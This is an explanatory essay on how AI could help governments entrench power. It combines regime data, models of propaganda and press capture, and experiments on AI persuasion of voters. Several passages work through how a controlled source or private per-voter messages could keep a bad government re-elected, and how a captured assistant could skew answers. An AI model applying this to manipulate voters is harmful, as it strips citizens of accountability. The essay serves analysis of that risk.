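# How AI could help governments entrench power and escape democratic accountability

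## What makes a government answerable, and how authoritarian regimes end

Advanced artificial intelligence could help a government stay in power however badly it governs. The risk applies to elected leaders who become more autocratic and to autocrats who become harder to overthrow. It also applies to AI overseers, the officials, agencies and company leaders who decide how a state builds, directs and checks its most capable AI systems. Entrenchment means changes that make those in power harder to remove, however well or badly they perform. In the extreme case, called lock-in, a regime or its aims could last for a very long time.

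The seriousness of this risk depends on how rulers have lost power so far, which has always involved other people. Rulers need people to count votes, collect taxes, carry rifles and report what is happening in the provinces. Any of these people can stop, or start doing the job for someone else. Rulers might use AI to do some of that work, or to monitor the people who do it so closely that none of them dares to stop.

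### The accountability sequence

A government is accountable when others can learn what it does, judge it, and punish or remove it. In a democracy, citizens first find out what the government did and judge it, deciding, for instance, whether a recession was the finance minister's fault or the result of global conditions. Then they vote or protest. Finally, the loser leaves office, which depends on election officials who report the true count and soldiers who obey the winner.

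A failure at any one step is usually enough to let a government escape accountability. An honest count does little good if voters believe in successes the government invented, and well-informed voters cannot remove a government if the army ignores the result.

Political scientists distinguish vertical accountability, to citizens through elections and protest, from horizontal accountability, to other state bodies such as courts, legislatures and auditors. Horizontal accountability works between elections and also supports vertical accountability, since a court may keep an opposition candidate on the ballot and an auditor may supply the figures that voters argue about.

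One can weaken without the other, as is happening in the United States. *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly assessment, puts American legislative constraints on the executive at their lowest point in over a century, after the measure lost a third of its value in 2025 (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The electoral parts of V-Dem's index stayed stable that year. This is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens democratic institutions, at a stage when voters can still remove that government.

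### Regime types and the present count

V-Dem classifies regimes into four types. A closed autocracy has no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy holds them, but the opposition lacks the press freedom, freedom to organise or honest vote count it would need to have a fair chance. An electoral democracy meets those conditions. A liberal democracy also protects civil liberties and equality before the law, and its courts and legislature constrain the executive. Electoral autocracies therefore differ from electoral democracies mostly in vertical accountability, while electoral democracies differ from liberal democracies mostly in horizontal accountability.

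Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies (57 electoral, 35 closed) and 87 democracies (56 electoral, 31 liberal) at the end of 2025. About 74% of the world's population lived in the autocracies. The classifications come from V-Dem, which has more than 4,200 scholars and country experts rate hundreds of features of each political system, and combines the ratings into indices with confidence intervals. Given those intervals, 13 of the democracies might be autocracies and 8 of the autocracies might be democracies, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The report moved the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy, but its score is close enough to the threshold that it might still be a liberal democracy.

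The totals hardly changed in a year. Democracy Without Borders, a non-governmental organisation, gives the previous count as 91 autocracies and 88 democracies. But totals are a poor guide to entrenchment, because a country can lose a great deal of accountability without crossing the line between democracy and autocracy, and an autocracy can become harsher without changing the count. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025. Nord and colleagues found 44 countries becoming more autocratic and 18 becoming more democratic. The first figure is down from a peak of 50 in 2021, but some countries left the list because they had become stable autocracies. The report gives Russia and Türkiye as examples.

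Governments weaken some links in the sequence more often than others. Comparing 2025 with 2015, Nord and colleagues found that government censorship of the media had become substantially worse in 44 countries, more than for any other indicator. Repression of civil society organisations had worsened in 39. The legislature's ability to investigate the executive had weakened in 31, and the independence of the bodies that run elections in 28. They note that freedom of expression is often the first to decline. This fits the sequence, because a government that controls what citizens learn has less need to stuff ballot boxes. Some regimes, called informational autocracies, rely mainly on this control, staying in power by convincing citizens that they are competent, with little open violence.

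### Why no ruler governs alone

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors developed selectorate theory, a formal account of how rulers depend on others. It describes any political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. Both are large in a democracy and small in a monarchy. In a one-party state where everybody votes, *S* is large and *W* is small.

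Leaders keep support by rewarding their backers, and the most efficient kind of reward depends on the size of *W*, the group whose support they need to stay in power. Private favours divided among millions of people are worth almost nothing to each, so a leader who needs that many backers does better by providing things everyone can use, such as roads or a working economy. A ruler who needs only a few hundred people can keep them happy with contracts and government posts, at everybody else's expense.

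Loyalty depends on the ratio of the two numbers. A backer who defects to a challenger cannot be sure the challenger will keep him on afterwards, and his chance of a place in the next coalition is roughly *W/S*. If the ruler needs 1,000 people out of a selectorate of a million, that chance is about one in a thousand, and the backer will probably stay loyal even if the pay is modest. If the ruler needs half the selectorate, the chance is one in two, and the ruler has to pay backers much more to keep them loyal.

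Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, accept the central claim that understanding an autocracy requires looking at the group whose support the dictator needs, but they object to describing that group by its size alone. A junta whose generals can overrule the president and the regime of a strongman who has jailed his rivals may have the same *W* and *S*, yet behave and fall differently. Geddes, Wright and Frantz also point out that the model treats both numbers as fixed, so it cannot explain how one kind of regime turns into another.

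That second objection limits how useful the theory is here. In its terms, the fear is that AI could shrink *W* by doing part of what backers used to do. Selectorate theory clearly predicts that a state with a smaller coalition will provide fewer public goods and that its leaders will spend less to keep supporters loyal. It doesn't predict whether the people being pushed out of the coalition would allow it to shrink.

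Svolik (2012), who also uses game theory, argues that a dictator faces two problems. Authoritarian control concerns the threat from the masses, and authoritarian power-sharing concerns the threat from the elites with whom the dictator rules. He uses these problems to explain why some dictators build a personal autocracy and last for decades, while elsewhere, as in China when he wrote, leadership changes were regular and followed institutional rules.

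Rulers usually guard against uprisings by strengthening their security forces, but this makes coups more dangerous, because a general strong enough to clear the main square is also strong enough to arrest the president. Much of the worry about AI and repression is about whether AI could let a ruler put down an uprising without adding to the threat of a coup.

### How autocracies have ended

When a dictator falls, the regime can survive, give way to another autocracy, or be replaced by a democracy. After extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the Egyptian regime continued. In Iran, protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and clerics with a different power base built a new autocracy. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in 2011, military and civilian elites who had supported him helped move the country towards democracy.

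Geddes and colleagues built their data set to keep these outcomes apart. It covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in countries with more than a million people. A regime, for them, is the set of formal and informal rules that decide which group the leaders come from and who influences policy. It ends when those rules change, whoever comes next. On this count about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought the regime down too, and more than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy. (Tunisia did not stay in that group. Nord and colleagues now list it as an electoral autocracy, after a self-coup that they date to 2022.)

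The median regime in the data lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for both military regimes and personalist ones, in which a single leader controls policy and appointments. A surviving military regime had about a 13% risk of collapsing within the next year, compared with about 2% for a monarchy. If the 2% risk were constant, half of all monarchies would still be standing after 34 years.

One dictatorship often follows another, so a citizen waiting for a government she can vote out typically has to wait longer than fourteen years. The median unbroken stretch of autocracy was 28 years, as measured by Polity, an older index of democracy.

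Geddes and colleagues recorded whether each regime lost power through an election, a coup, a popular uprising, an insurgency, a foreign invasion or a change of rules by insiders, then compared coerced endings with the rest. Force or the threat of it ended more than 80% of the personalist regimes that fell and more than 60% of the dominant-party regimes. Military regimes more often left without coercion, perhaps because officers can return to the barracks. Fewer than one in five coerced breakdowns produced a democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the uncoerced ones. Geddes and colleagues make clear that this comparison has no controls, and the same conditions that lead a regime to negotiate may also make democracy likely afterwards.

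Figures for individual routes are harder to find. A teaching text from Saylor Academy cites a data set in which a third of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012 fell to coups by the military or other insiders, and only 7% to nonviolent mass protest. These figures are second-hand, and because they count leaders, they can't be compared directly with the regime data. The text adds that coups have since become much rarer and exits through protest more common. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe the same shift since the Cold War in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, and attribute it partly to the decline of military rule. Military regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990, but less than 10% when they wrote, after the Arab Spring.

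If protests now remove more of the authoritarian rulers whom coups would once have removed, technology that prevents protest could stop a larger share of removals than it would have in 1970. But it is hard to count removals by protest and by coup separately, because protesters seldom remove a ruler by themselves. They succeed when the security forces hold back or the ruler's allies decide that he can't stay in power.

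Rulers also have personal reasons to stay in power. In the Geddes data, 69% of ousted personalist dictators went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed by their successors, compared with 37% of leaders from dominant-party regimes. Fallen leaders escaped punishment more often when a democracy replaced the old autocracy (60%) than when a new autocracy did (27%). Personalist regimes have made up a growing share of autocracies since the Second World War, so more of today's autocrats are the type with the most to lose by leaving.

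An autocrat who holds an election takes a risk and sometimes loses, but elections can also strengthen a regime. *Autocratic Elections*, an article on how voting affects the survival of such regimes, finds that the danger is concentrated just before and after the vote. It also describes a longer-term effect, in which electoral institutions can improve a regime's capacity to repress opponents and buy off potential ones. Mexico's ruling party, the PRI, won the 1982 presidential election with 74.4% of the vote and kept the presidency until 2000. For decades its presidents had picked their own successors, which reduced the danger of leadership changes, when regimes also tend to break down.

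The Geddes data are weakest on this sort of regime. Majalla's *Paths to Power*, a review of the same three authors' book *How Dictatorships Work*, argues that dividing regimes sharply into democracies and autocracies overlooks hybrids, where the incumbent has an unfair advantage but can still lose. It adds that the data stop in 2010. Electoral autocracy is now the most common regime type in the world, so the historical rates are only a rough baseline for how today's autocracies will end.

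Writers on the harshest regimes most often cite succession and foreign defeat as the reasons they end. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, attributes the fall of totalitarian states to outside competition, internal resistance and the death or departure of leaders. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany after 12 years in power and the Khmer Rouge after four. The Soviet Union collapsed within a few years of Mikhail Gorbachev becoming leader. These are only a few cases, and the Kim dynasty in North Korea has so far survived all three threats, including two successions.

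### What a ruler does not know

Information also has to flow upwards. A ruler who frightens his advisers gets flattering reports, and so makes bad decisions without noticing. The economist Ronald Wintrobe named this the dictator's dilemma. Putkaradze (2024), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, turned it into a small model:

$$dv = \alpha(-v + e)\,dt + \sigma\,dW_t$$

Here *v* is the gap between what is happening and what the ruler planned, say in the grain harvest, *e* is the distortion that advisers add, and the last term stands for random shocks such as bad weather. The ruler sees only *v − e* and corrects for it with strength *α*. This correction pulls the gap towards *e*, which is zero if advisers are honest. If they lie, the country drifts from the plan by the amount of the distortion, while the reports the ruler receives look fine. Putkaradze assumes that advisers who have started to lie cannot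 safely stop, so the distortion only grows. Control then works for some months to a year and decays over many years.

The result depends mostly on this assumption, since the system becomes more stable when Putkaradze lets advisers quietly correct themselves. Putkaradze also checks the model against only one historical series, Soviet grain production from 1928 to 1940, so it is suggestive at best as an account of why regimes fall. But it identifies a weakness that a ruler could repair with information that doesn't come from people protecting their careers, and Putkaradze cites work by others on whether internet control and AI could supply it. Accurate information could help such a government do its job better, and could also help the ruler work out which military officers to dismiss.

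The routes to removal overlap, since an uprising may work by causing an elite split and a lost war may set off a coup. Each still depends on particular people being willing to act, and on what they know when they decide:

| Route to removal | Who has to cooperate | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Election defeat | Voters, election officials, and soldiers who accept the result | How the government has performed; the true count |
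| Removal by a court or legislature | Judges, legislators, and officials who carry out the ruling | What the executive has done, including in secret |
| Popular uprising | Protesters and strikers; police and soldiers who hold back | That many others are angry and will turn out too |
| Coup | Officers and the troops under them | Who else will join, without the ruler finding out |
| Elite split or negotiated exit | Party leaders, ministers, financial backers | That the ruler is weak, and that they will be safe afterwards |
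| Failed succession | Rival heirs and the factions behind them | Whom the army and the party will follow |
| Insurgency or foreign defeat | Fighters or foreign armies; defenders who give up | How strong the regime's forces really are |

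## How propaganda can separate election results from performance

A government that controls enough of what voters hear could fail for years and still keep winning elections in which every vote is counted correctly. Economists have modelled the limits of this effect, and their models help identify what AI would have to change to extend them.

### Voting on the record

In a retrospective-voting model, voters judge the incumbent by his record and re-elect him if they think he is good enough, usually at least as good as the challenger is likely to be. Robert Barro and John Ferejohn, who developed early versions, focused mainly on discipline, the idea that a politician who wants another term has a reason to behave. James Fearon put more weight on selection, in which voters use the record to identify and keep honest, able politicians.

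Poor information weakens both politicians' incentive to govern well and voters' ability to select good governments. Suppose a further term is worth *R* to a politician, who wins it with probability *p* after governing well and *q* after governing badly. He will govern well if he would gain less than (*p* − *q*)*R* from governing badly, for instance by steering contracts to his brother. If voters see everything, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so he will resist any temptation worth less than a full term. If voters know so little that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, he will resist only temptations worth less than a fifth of a term. These voters will also throw out 40% of good governments and keep 40% of bad ones.

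This kind of noise hurts good governments as well as protecting bad ones. Propaganda is more useful to a ruler because its errors all favour him, though voters who know about the bias can partly correct for it.

### What a controlled source can achieve

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) examines how far one person can influence another who reasons perfectly and knows that the information was chosen to influence her. In its example, a prosecutor decides what investigation to put before a judge. The same numbers apply to a government that sets the editorial policy of a country's main news source.

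Say voters think there is a 0.3 chance that the government is good, and will re-elect it if that chance reaches 0.5. With no news at all, they vote it out. With complete news, they keep it exactly when it is good, so it wins 30% of the time. Now let the government's source always praise a good government, and praise a bad one with probability 3/7. A voter who hears praise applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{good}\mid\text{praise}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\times\frac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

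Praise appears 60% of the time and is just convincing enough for voters to re-elect the government, so its chance of re-election doubles from 30% to 60%. Voters know the source is biased, but praise is still some evidence that the government is good, because good governments get it more often than bad ones.

The government couldn't win more often by having the source praise bad governments more. If the source praised them 4/7 of the time, praise would appear in 70% of elections, but it would raise voters' belief that the government is good only to 0.43, and the government would lose every time. Rational voters' beliefs must average 0.3, their starting belief, so if winning requires a belief of 0.5, the government can win at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of the time.

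This is still very bad for voters. Suppose they re-elect an incumbent only if it has at least a 50% chance of being good, because that is the chance that a challenger is good. Fully informed voters would get a good government 65% of the time, by keeping good incumbents and replacing the rest with challengers. With the controlled source, they get one 50% of the time, the same as if they ignored the news and voted out every incumbent. The government gets all the benefit of the information, even though no voter makes a mistake.

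An independent source helps. If it reveals the truth half the time, whatever the truth is, the government wins 30% of elections in which the truth is revealed and 60% of the others, or 45% overall. A second source that also reveals the truth half the time, independently of the first, lowers the overall figure to 37.5%. If the second source only repeats the first, the figure stays at 45%.

This source's effect depends on it confirming good governments as well as exposing bad ones. Suppose instead that it only reports scandals and catches half of the bad governments. Voters then take the absence of a scandal as a good sign, so the controlled source can praise bad governments more often, 6/7 of the time. Scandals still remove half of those governments, so a bad government survives with probability 3/7 and the overall chance of survival returns to 0.6. In this example, scandal reporting helps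 only when it catches more than 4/7 of bad governments.

All of this assumes that voters discount what they hear. If they take praise at face value, the source can get every government re-elected by praising it. This can happen even if voters are somewhat sceptical. If they think the source praises bad governments one time in five, when it actually always does, they will be 68% sure that the government is good after each broadcast.

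| What voters hear | Good government wins | Bad government wins | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No news | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full truth | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| A controlled source, which they discount | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus the truth half the time | 1 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| A controlled source, which they believe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same, plus the truth half the time | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

The gap between the second and third columns measures how much performance still affects the election result. It falls to zero only when voters have no news at all, or when the controlled source is their only one and they believe it.

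Kamenica and Gentzkow also assume that the sender cannot distort or hide a result once it is known, but governments often can. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* covers the case in which a leader sometimes dictates an official body's message and the audience can't tell when. In the election example, a bad government would dictate praise whenever it could. If it can do so more than 3/7 of the time, the source's praise no longer persuades anyone, even if the source is honest the rest of the time. A government with sceptical voters is therefore better off with a source that has some real independence than with one that everybody knows it dictates.

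### Informational autocracy

In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) built a theory of informational autocracy on similar reasoning. In their model, the public will overthrow a dictator it believes is incompetent. It judges him by its own living standards, his propaganda, and whatever an informed elite manages to publish. The elite knows how competent he is but is too small to remove him alone.

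An incompetent dictator survives by making his incompetence look like bad luck. When the economy does well, he gives the public only what a competent ruler would deliver in a recession, and spends the rest on propaganda and silencing critics. People see modest living standards, convincing propaganda and no criticism, just as they would under a competent ruler in a recession. If the economy does badly, he has no money to divert and loses power.

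A ruler can spend money on propaganda, on censoring the elite's media, or on buying the elite's silence. Censorship and bribery are substitutes, since both stop criticism from reaching the public, but propaganda works only alongside one of them. If his propaganda convinces people with probability 0.8 and he blocks half of the critical messages, his chance of staying in power is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. More propaganda can't raise that chance above 0.5 while half of the criticism gets through.

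In the model, rulers use force as a last resort, partly because a public that sees major repression can infer that the ruler had no better option. This would explain why many modern autocrats hide their violence, while earlier ones advertised it. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Among those who took office in the 1980s, 62% had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who at some point held more than 1,000 political prisoners fell from 59% of the 1970s cohort to 16% of the 2000s cohort. Better monitoring by human rights groups should have pushed the later figures up, so the real decline may be steeper.

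The decline fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because foreign pressure and the spread of education could also have discouraged governments from using violence. The Gallup World Poll offers more direct support. In democracies, highly educated people are more likely than others to approve of their government, while in authoritarian states they tend to be more critical of it and more aware of censorship. This pattern fits the theory, which depends on the elite being better informed than the public.

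Some of the regimes Guriev and Treisman describe return to open force, as Türkiye's may have done after the 2016 coup attempt. Others lose elections, as Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary did in 2026.

In this theory, cheaper propaganda makes the elite harder to bribe. Once propaganda convinces nearly everyone, the ruler's survival depends on the elite's message, so the elite asks more for its silence. Guriev and Treisman therefore expect such a ruler to turn from bribery towards censorship. Cheaper propaganda also limits the ruler, because the public stops believing convincing signs of competence if it knows that an incompetent leader could easily produce them, just as voters stop believing a source that praises bad governments more than 3/7 of the time.

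The public also updates its opinion of a ruler each time he survives in office, and that opinion can rise even while living standards fall. It rises as long as incompetent rulers succeed in deceiving the public less often than competent rulers have a poor year. If deception works more often than that, survival becomes a sign of incompetence, the ruler's reputation declines, and the public eventually removes him whatever he broadcasts. So a ruler who deceives very effectively may do better in any given year but not last as long as one with cruder methods.

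The size of the informed elite matters most in the later version of the theory. In *A theory of informational autocracy*, Guriev and Treisman (2020) find that informational autocracies replace violent ones once this elite is large enough, then give way to democracy when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor.

### How many outlets a government has to buy

Besley and Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2005) models how democratic governments silence a press that is formally free. In it, *n* media outlets may find proof that the incumbent is bad, and those that publish it share an audience worth *a*. The incumbent values re-election at *r* and can pay each outlet to keep quiet.

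A payment to match an outlet's normal share of the audience isn't enough. If every other outlet has gone quiet, the one that publishes gets the entire audience, so the incumbent has to pay each of them as though it were the only source of news in the country. Bribes also lose value on the way, because the law limits how politicians can pay newspapers. Besley and Prat write this loss as *τ*, the amount the incumbent must spend for each unit the outlet receives. Silencing everyone costs *nτa*, and the incumbent can afford it only if

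$$n < \frac{r}{\tau a}$$

If office is worth 100, the audience 10, and *τ* is 2, each outlet costs 20. If there are four outlets, the incumbent can buy them all for 80 and still profit, but six would cost 120, more than office is worth, so he buys none and the news comes out. Silencing only five of the six would gain him nothing, since in this model one outlet is enough to inform everybody.

Once the government has captured the press, even without censoring anything, voters can't tell good incumbents from bad, and turnover falls to zero in the simplest version of Besley and Prat's model. Politicians also steal more because they are less likely to get caught. Alberto Fujimori's government in Peru spent more than $36 million a year on the main television channels, according to figures cited by Guriev and Treisman. Besley and Prat note that the bribes to the media were about a hundred times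 larger than those to judges and politicians, which suggests that Fujimori's intelligence chief considered television the most serious check on the government.

Ownership affects the price of influencing a media outlet through *τ*. State broadcasters are usually the cheapest to influence, unless they have protected governance like the BBC's. A government can use favourable regulation or a road contract to reward an owner who has other businesses. Widely held private companies are the most expensive to influence, and foreign owners may also be harder to influence.

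Besley and Prat also model outlets that choose how much to spend on investigation. In this version, a few outlets invest heavily in reporters while many others discover very little, and the government buys only the good ones. A country can therefore have thousands of news sites and still have a captured press. A low number of scandals isn't reassuring either, because it could mean that the media are extremely independent or extremely easy to control.

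The model assumes that outlets can print only what they can verify, so the government can suppress news but not fabricate it. It also assumes that voters believe what they read.

### When criticism helps the government

*The Political Economy of Alternative Realities* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2024) drops that last assumption. In its model, a politician tells voters that journalists, judges and experts are conspiring against him because they hate his ideology. The story is false, but some voters come to think it might be true and reason correctly from that false premise.

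In the model, the elite actually reports honestly, and only bad politicians spread the conspiracy story, since good ones can expect praise. In the world the story describes, the elite attacks the politician whatever he does, and even a good politician has to warn people about it. Criticism is therefore certain if the story is true, but occurs only some of the time if it is false. A receptive voter who hears criticism becomes surer of the conspiracy and thinks slightly better of the politician.

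Suppose there is a 0.6 chance that the politician is good, the elite's information is right 90% of the time, and the propaganda leads a receptive voter to start by giving the conspiracy a 0.7 chance of being real. If there is a conspiracy, every politician tells the story, but if there isn't, only bad ones do, so hearing him tell it raises her belief in the conspiracy to 0.85. She then thinks there is a 0.51 chance that he is good. When the newspapers criticise him, this rises to 0.52, and her belief in the conspiracy rises to 0.87. A voter who never noticed the propaganda would put his chance of being good at 0.14 after the same criticism. If the newspapers praised him instead, the receptive voter would rule out the conspiracy, because conspirators would never praise him. She would then conclude that he is bad, because only bad politicians tell the story when there is no conspiracy.

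Besley and Prat's remedy of more independent media outlets doesn't work on these voters, because it would only give them more criticism to explain away. The politician also gains a reason to choose policies that experts will attack, even when he knows the policies are harmful.

Szeidl and Szucs apply the model to Donald Trump, Orbán and Benjamin Netanyahu. Trump's support among Republican voters rose as prosecutors indicted him four times in 2023, whereas Richard Nixon lost Republican support after Watergate. They also report that scandals involving Republican candidates for the House of Representatives increased donations from Trump-supporting Republicans. This supports the claim that criticism can backfire, but it is weaker evidence that belief in a conspiracy is the reason, because loyal partisans might rally round a candidate under attack without believing in one. Szeidl and Szucs concede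 that they have no direct evidence that the politicians' messages caused their supporters' false beliefs in these countries. Their main model assumes that propaganda can create the belief.

The propaganda also works only if voters find the conspiracy plausible, so the elite has to dislike the politician's ideology enough to want him gone. Voters who don't believe the story still respond to criticism in the usual way.

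### What AI could change

The most obvious thing AI could change is the cost of each message. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed experiments up to 2024 and concluded that the main effect of language models at that stage was to produce persuasive material quickly and cheaply, at about the level of a human writer. Experiments are needed to measure the average persuasive effect of newer systems against a control group. Judging by the theoretical models, lower cost alone helps a government only until voters take it into account, so the risk is greatest before they do. People used to a time when a convincing video of a new hospital required a real hospital will give such videos too much weight. In the election example, a moderate mistake of that kind was enough to let a bad government win every time.

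Tailoring messages could matter more than the early experiments suggest. None of the three studies in the review that directly compared targeted with untargeted messages found a significant difference in how far they moved attitudes. But those studies tailored the argument to each person, whereas a government-controlled source could give different people different accounts of the facts, which raises the limit on persuasion in the Kamenica and Gentzkow example.

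If the source sends each voter a private message, it needs to persuade only a bare majority when the government is bad. In six out of seven elections with a bad government, the source praises the government to a random half of the electorate (plus one voter) and criticises it to the rest. In the seventh, it criticises the government to everyone. Each voter still hears a bad government praised about 3/7 of the time, so praise is as convincing as before. But the bad government now wins six elections out of seven, and the overall chance of re-election rises from 0.6 to about 0.9. This works only if people vote on their own message and don't compare messages. Two neighbours who discovered that their messages differed would know the government was bad, because the source praises a good government to everyone.

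The number of independent sources could fall even as the number of sites grows, because AI can rewrite one reporter's story for a thousand websites without adding any new reporting. If readers get the story from a summary and no longer visit the newspaper, its audience revenue *a* shrinks and it becomes cheaper to silence. AI could also have the opposite effect by helping a small newsroom search procurement records or ordinary citizens understand an audit. That would enlarge the informed elite, and in Guriev and Treisman's theory, a large enough informed elite makes an informational autocracy too expensive to run.

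A government that controlled the AI assistants people consult would affect several of these quantities at once. Assistants answer in private, so different people can get different answers without noticing. They can also filter what readers see from other sources. If an assistant left out the independent source's findings half the time, voters in the earlier example would learn the truth in a quarter of elections, and the government's chance of winning would rise from 0.45 to 0.525. In Besley and Prat's terms, a government that can't afford to buy six newspapers might need to buy only two assistants if most people read the newspapers through them.

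Summerfield and colleagues warn that even weak biases in widely used assistants could shift the distribution of political beliefs. They add that early measurements probably overstated the bias because researchers often forced models to choose between fixed answers to political questions. In ordinary use, the models tended to give balanced replies or decline to take sides. This balance came from how companies trained them, and the same models would readily adopt other political views when told to. An assistant that is accurate about train times, tax forms and most news would have the credibility that a ruler needs and a state broadcaster often lacks, so its users would have little reason to discount the few answers that someone had altered.

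### If the opposition has the same tools

Rivals can mass-produce messages too, so sheer volume may largely cancel out, but this doesn't restore accountability. If both sides can fabricate convincing evidence, sensible voters ignore both and fall back on what they already thought. Incumbents gain no general advantage from this, but one whom voters initially rated at 0.3 always loses and one rated at 0.6 always wins, regardless of how they governed.

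Competition works much better when rivals can obtain real evidence. An opposition that could prove its case against every bad government would bring the chance of re-election in the original example back down to 0.3. To do so, it needs access to accounts, officials and places, and a way to reach voters who are willing to believe it. A government that has closed the records loses little by letting the opposition use the same language model.

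A government can also license a media company, prosecute it or award it contracts, while an opposition party can only promise to do so later. The difference is greatest with AI assistants, because the opposition can build its own but can't order the company behind the popular one to change its answers. Besley and Prat's result therefore still holds when everyone has AI, as does Guriev and Treisman's point that propaganda works best for a ruler who can also stop others from replying.

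Opposition parties can use conspiracy stories too, which makes the problem worse. An opposition party can persuade its supporters that hostile judges and journalists are lying about it, and their distrust then protects it once it wins office. If both large parties did this, power could keep changing hands at elections while neither lost many of its supporters' votes for governing badly.

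## How far AI persuasion moves voters

Researchers have paid tens of thousands of people to discuss politics with AI systems and measured how far their opinions moved. They usually report the persuasion effect, which is the average change in attitude or behaviour that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group. A conversation of about ten minutes with a good model can move people's opinion of a policy by ten points on a 100-point scale. A government that gave everyone a chatbot would not necessarily gain ten points in an election.

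### The effect of one conversation

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The 2,306 American participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump), and wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI system that argued for either Harris or Trump, chosen at random. Afterwards, the two groups' average ratings differed by 2.9 points, adjusting for their initial ratings.

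This experiment had no neutral control group, so the 2.9 points is the gap between people the AI tried to persuade toward one candidate and people it tried to persuade toward the other. If the AI was equally persuasive for both candidates, it moved people by about 1.5 points each way. The gaps were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada (10.0 points) and Poland (9.9 points), or about five points each way by the same assumption.

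The conversations also changed voting intentions. Canadians who talked to an AI supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to one supporting his rival, Pierre Poilievre. The equivalent figures in the United States were 3.1 points for Harris and 2.2 for Trump.

Opinions moved much further when Massachusetts was about to vote on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among people with moderate views, those whose AI argued for legalisation were 22.7 points more favourable to it than those whose AI argued against. The figure is imprecise because the comparison included only 193 people, but a larger effect is plausible, since people presumably have firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics. A government might therefore find it easier to win a technical referendum on, say, the powers of a constitutional court than to get an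 unpopular president re-elected.

The largest experiments measured opinions on policies. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the strongest models available in spring 2025 moved people between 9 and 12 points towards the position the researchers assigned, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average.

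### AI against expert persuaders

Human persuaders also sway people, so a government that switches to AI gains only the difference in persuasive effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured that difference in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

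AI beat the toughest human opponents, 56 competitive debaters, by 4.6 points. All of the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone would argue for, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect against the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
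|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how much each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They became slightly more persuasive, but the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

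When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and message length, its lead over them fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the unrestricted AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims the AI made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

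This suggests that AI's advantage comes mostly from saying more, not from any special rhetorical skill. But even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion debater. Few people can debate that well, whereas a ruling party with enough computing power could assign such an AI to every voter willing to talk.

### Facts, true and false

Supplying information seems to matter most for changing opinions. When Lin and colleagues told the AI not to use facts, the gap between the two groups shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, which was most of the effect. In the 2025 British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that basic instruction.

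Tailoring arguments to the individual added little to their persuasive effect, as in earlier experiments. Giving models information about the person they were talking to raised the effect by only 0.4 points on average, and never by more than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

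Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interactive messages either. In the larger British experiments, however, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%.

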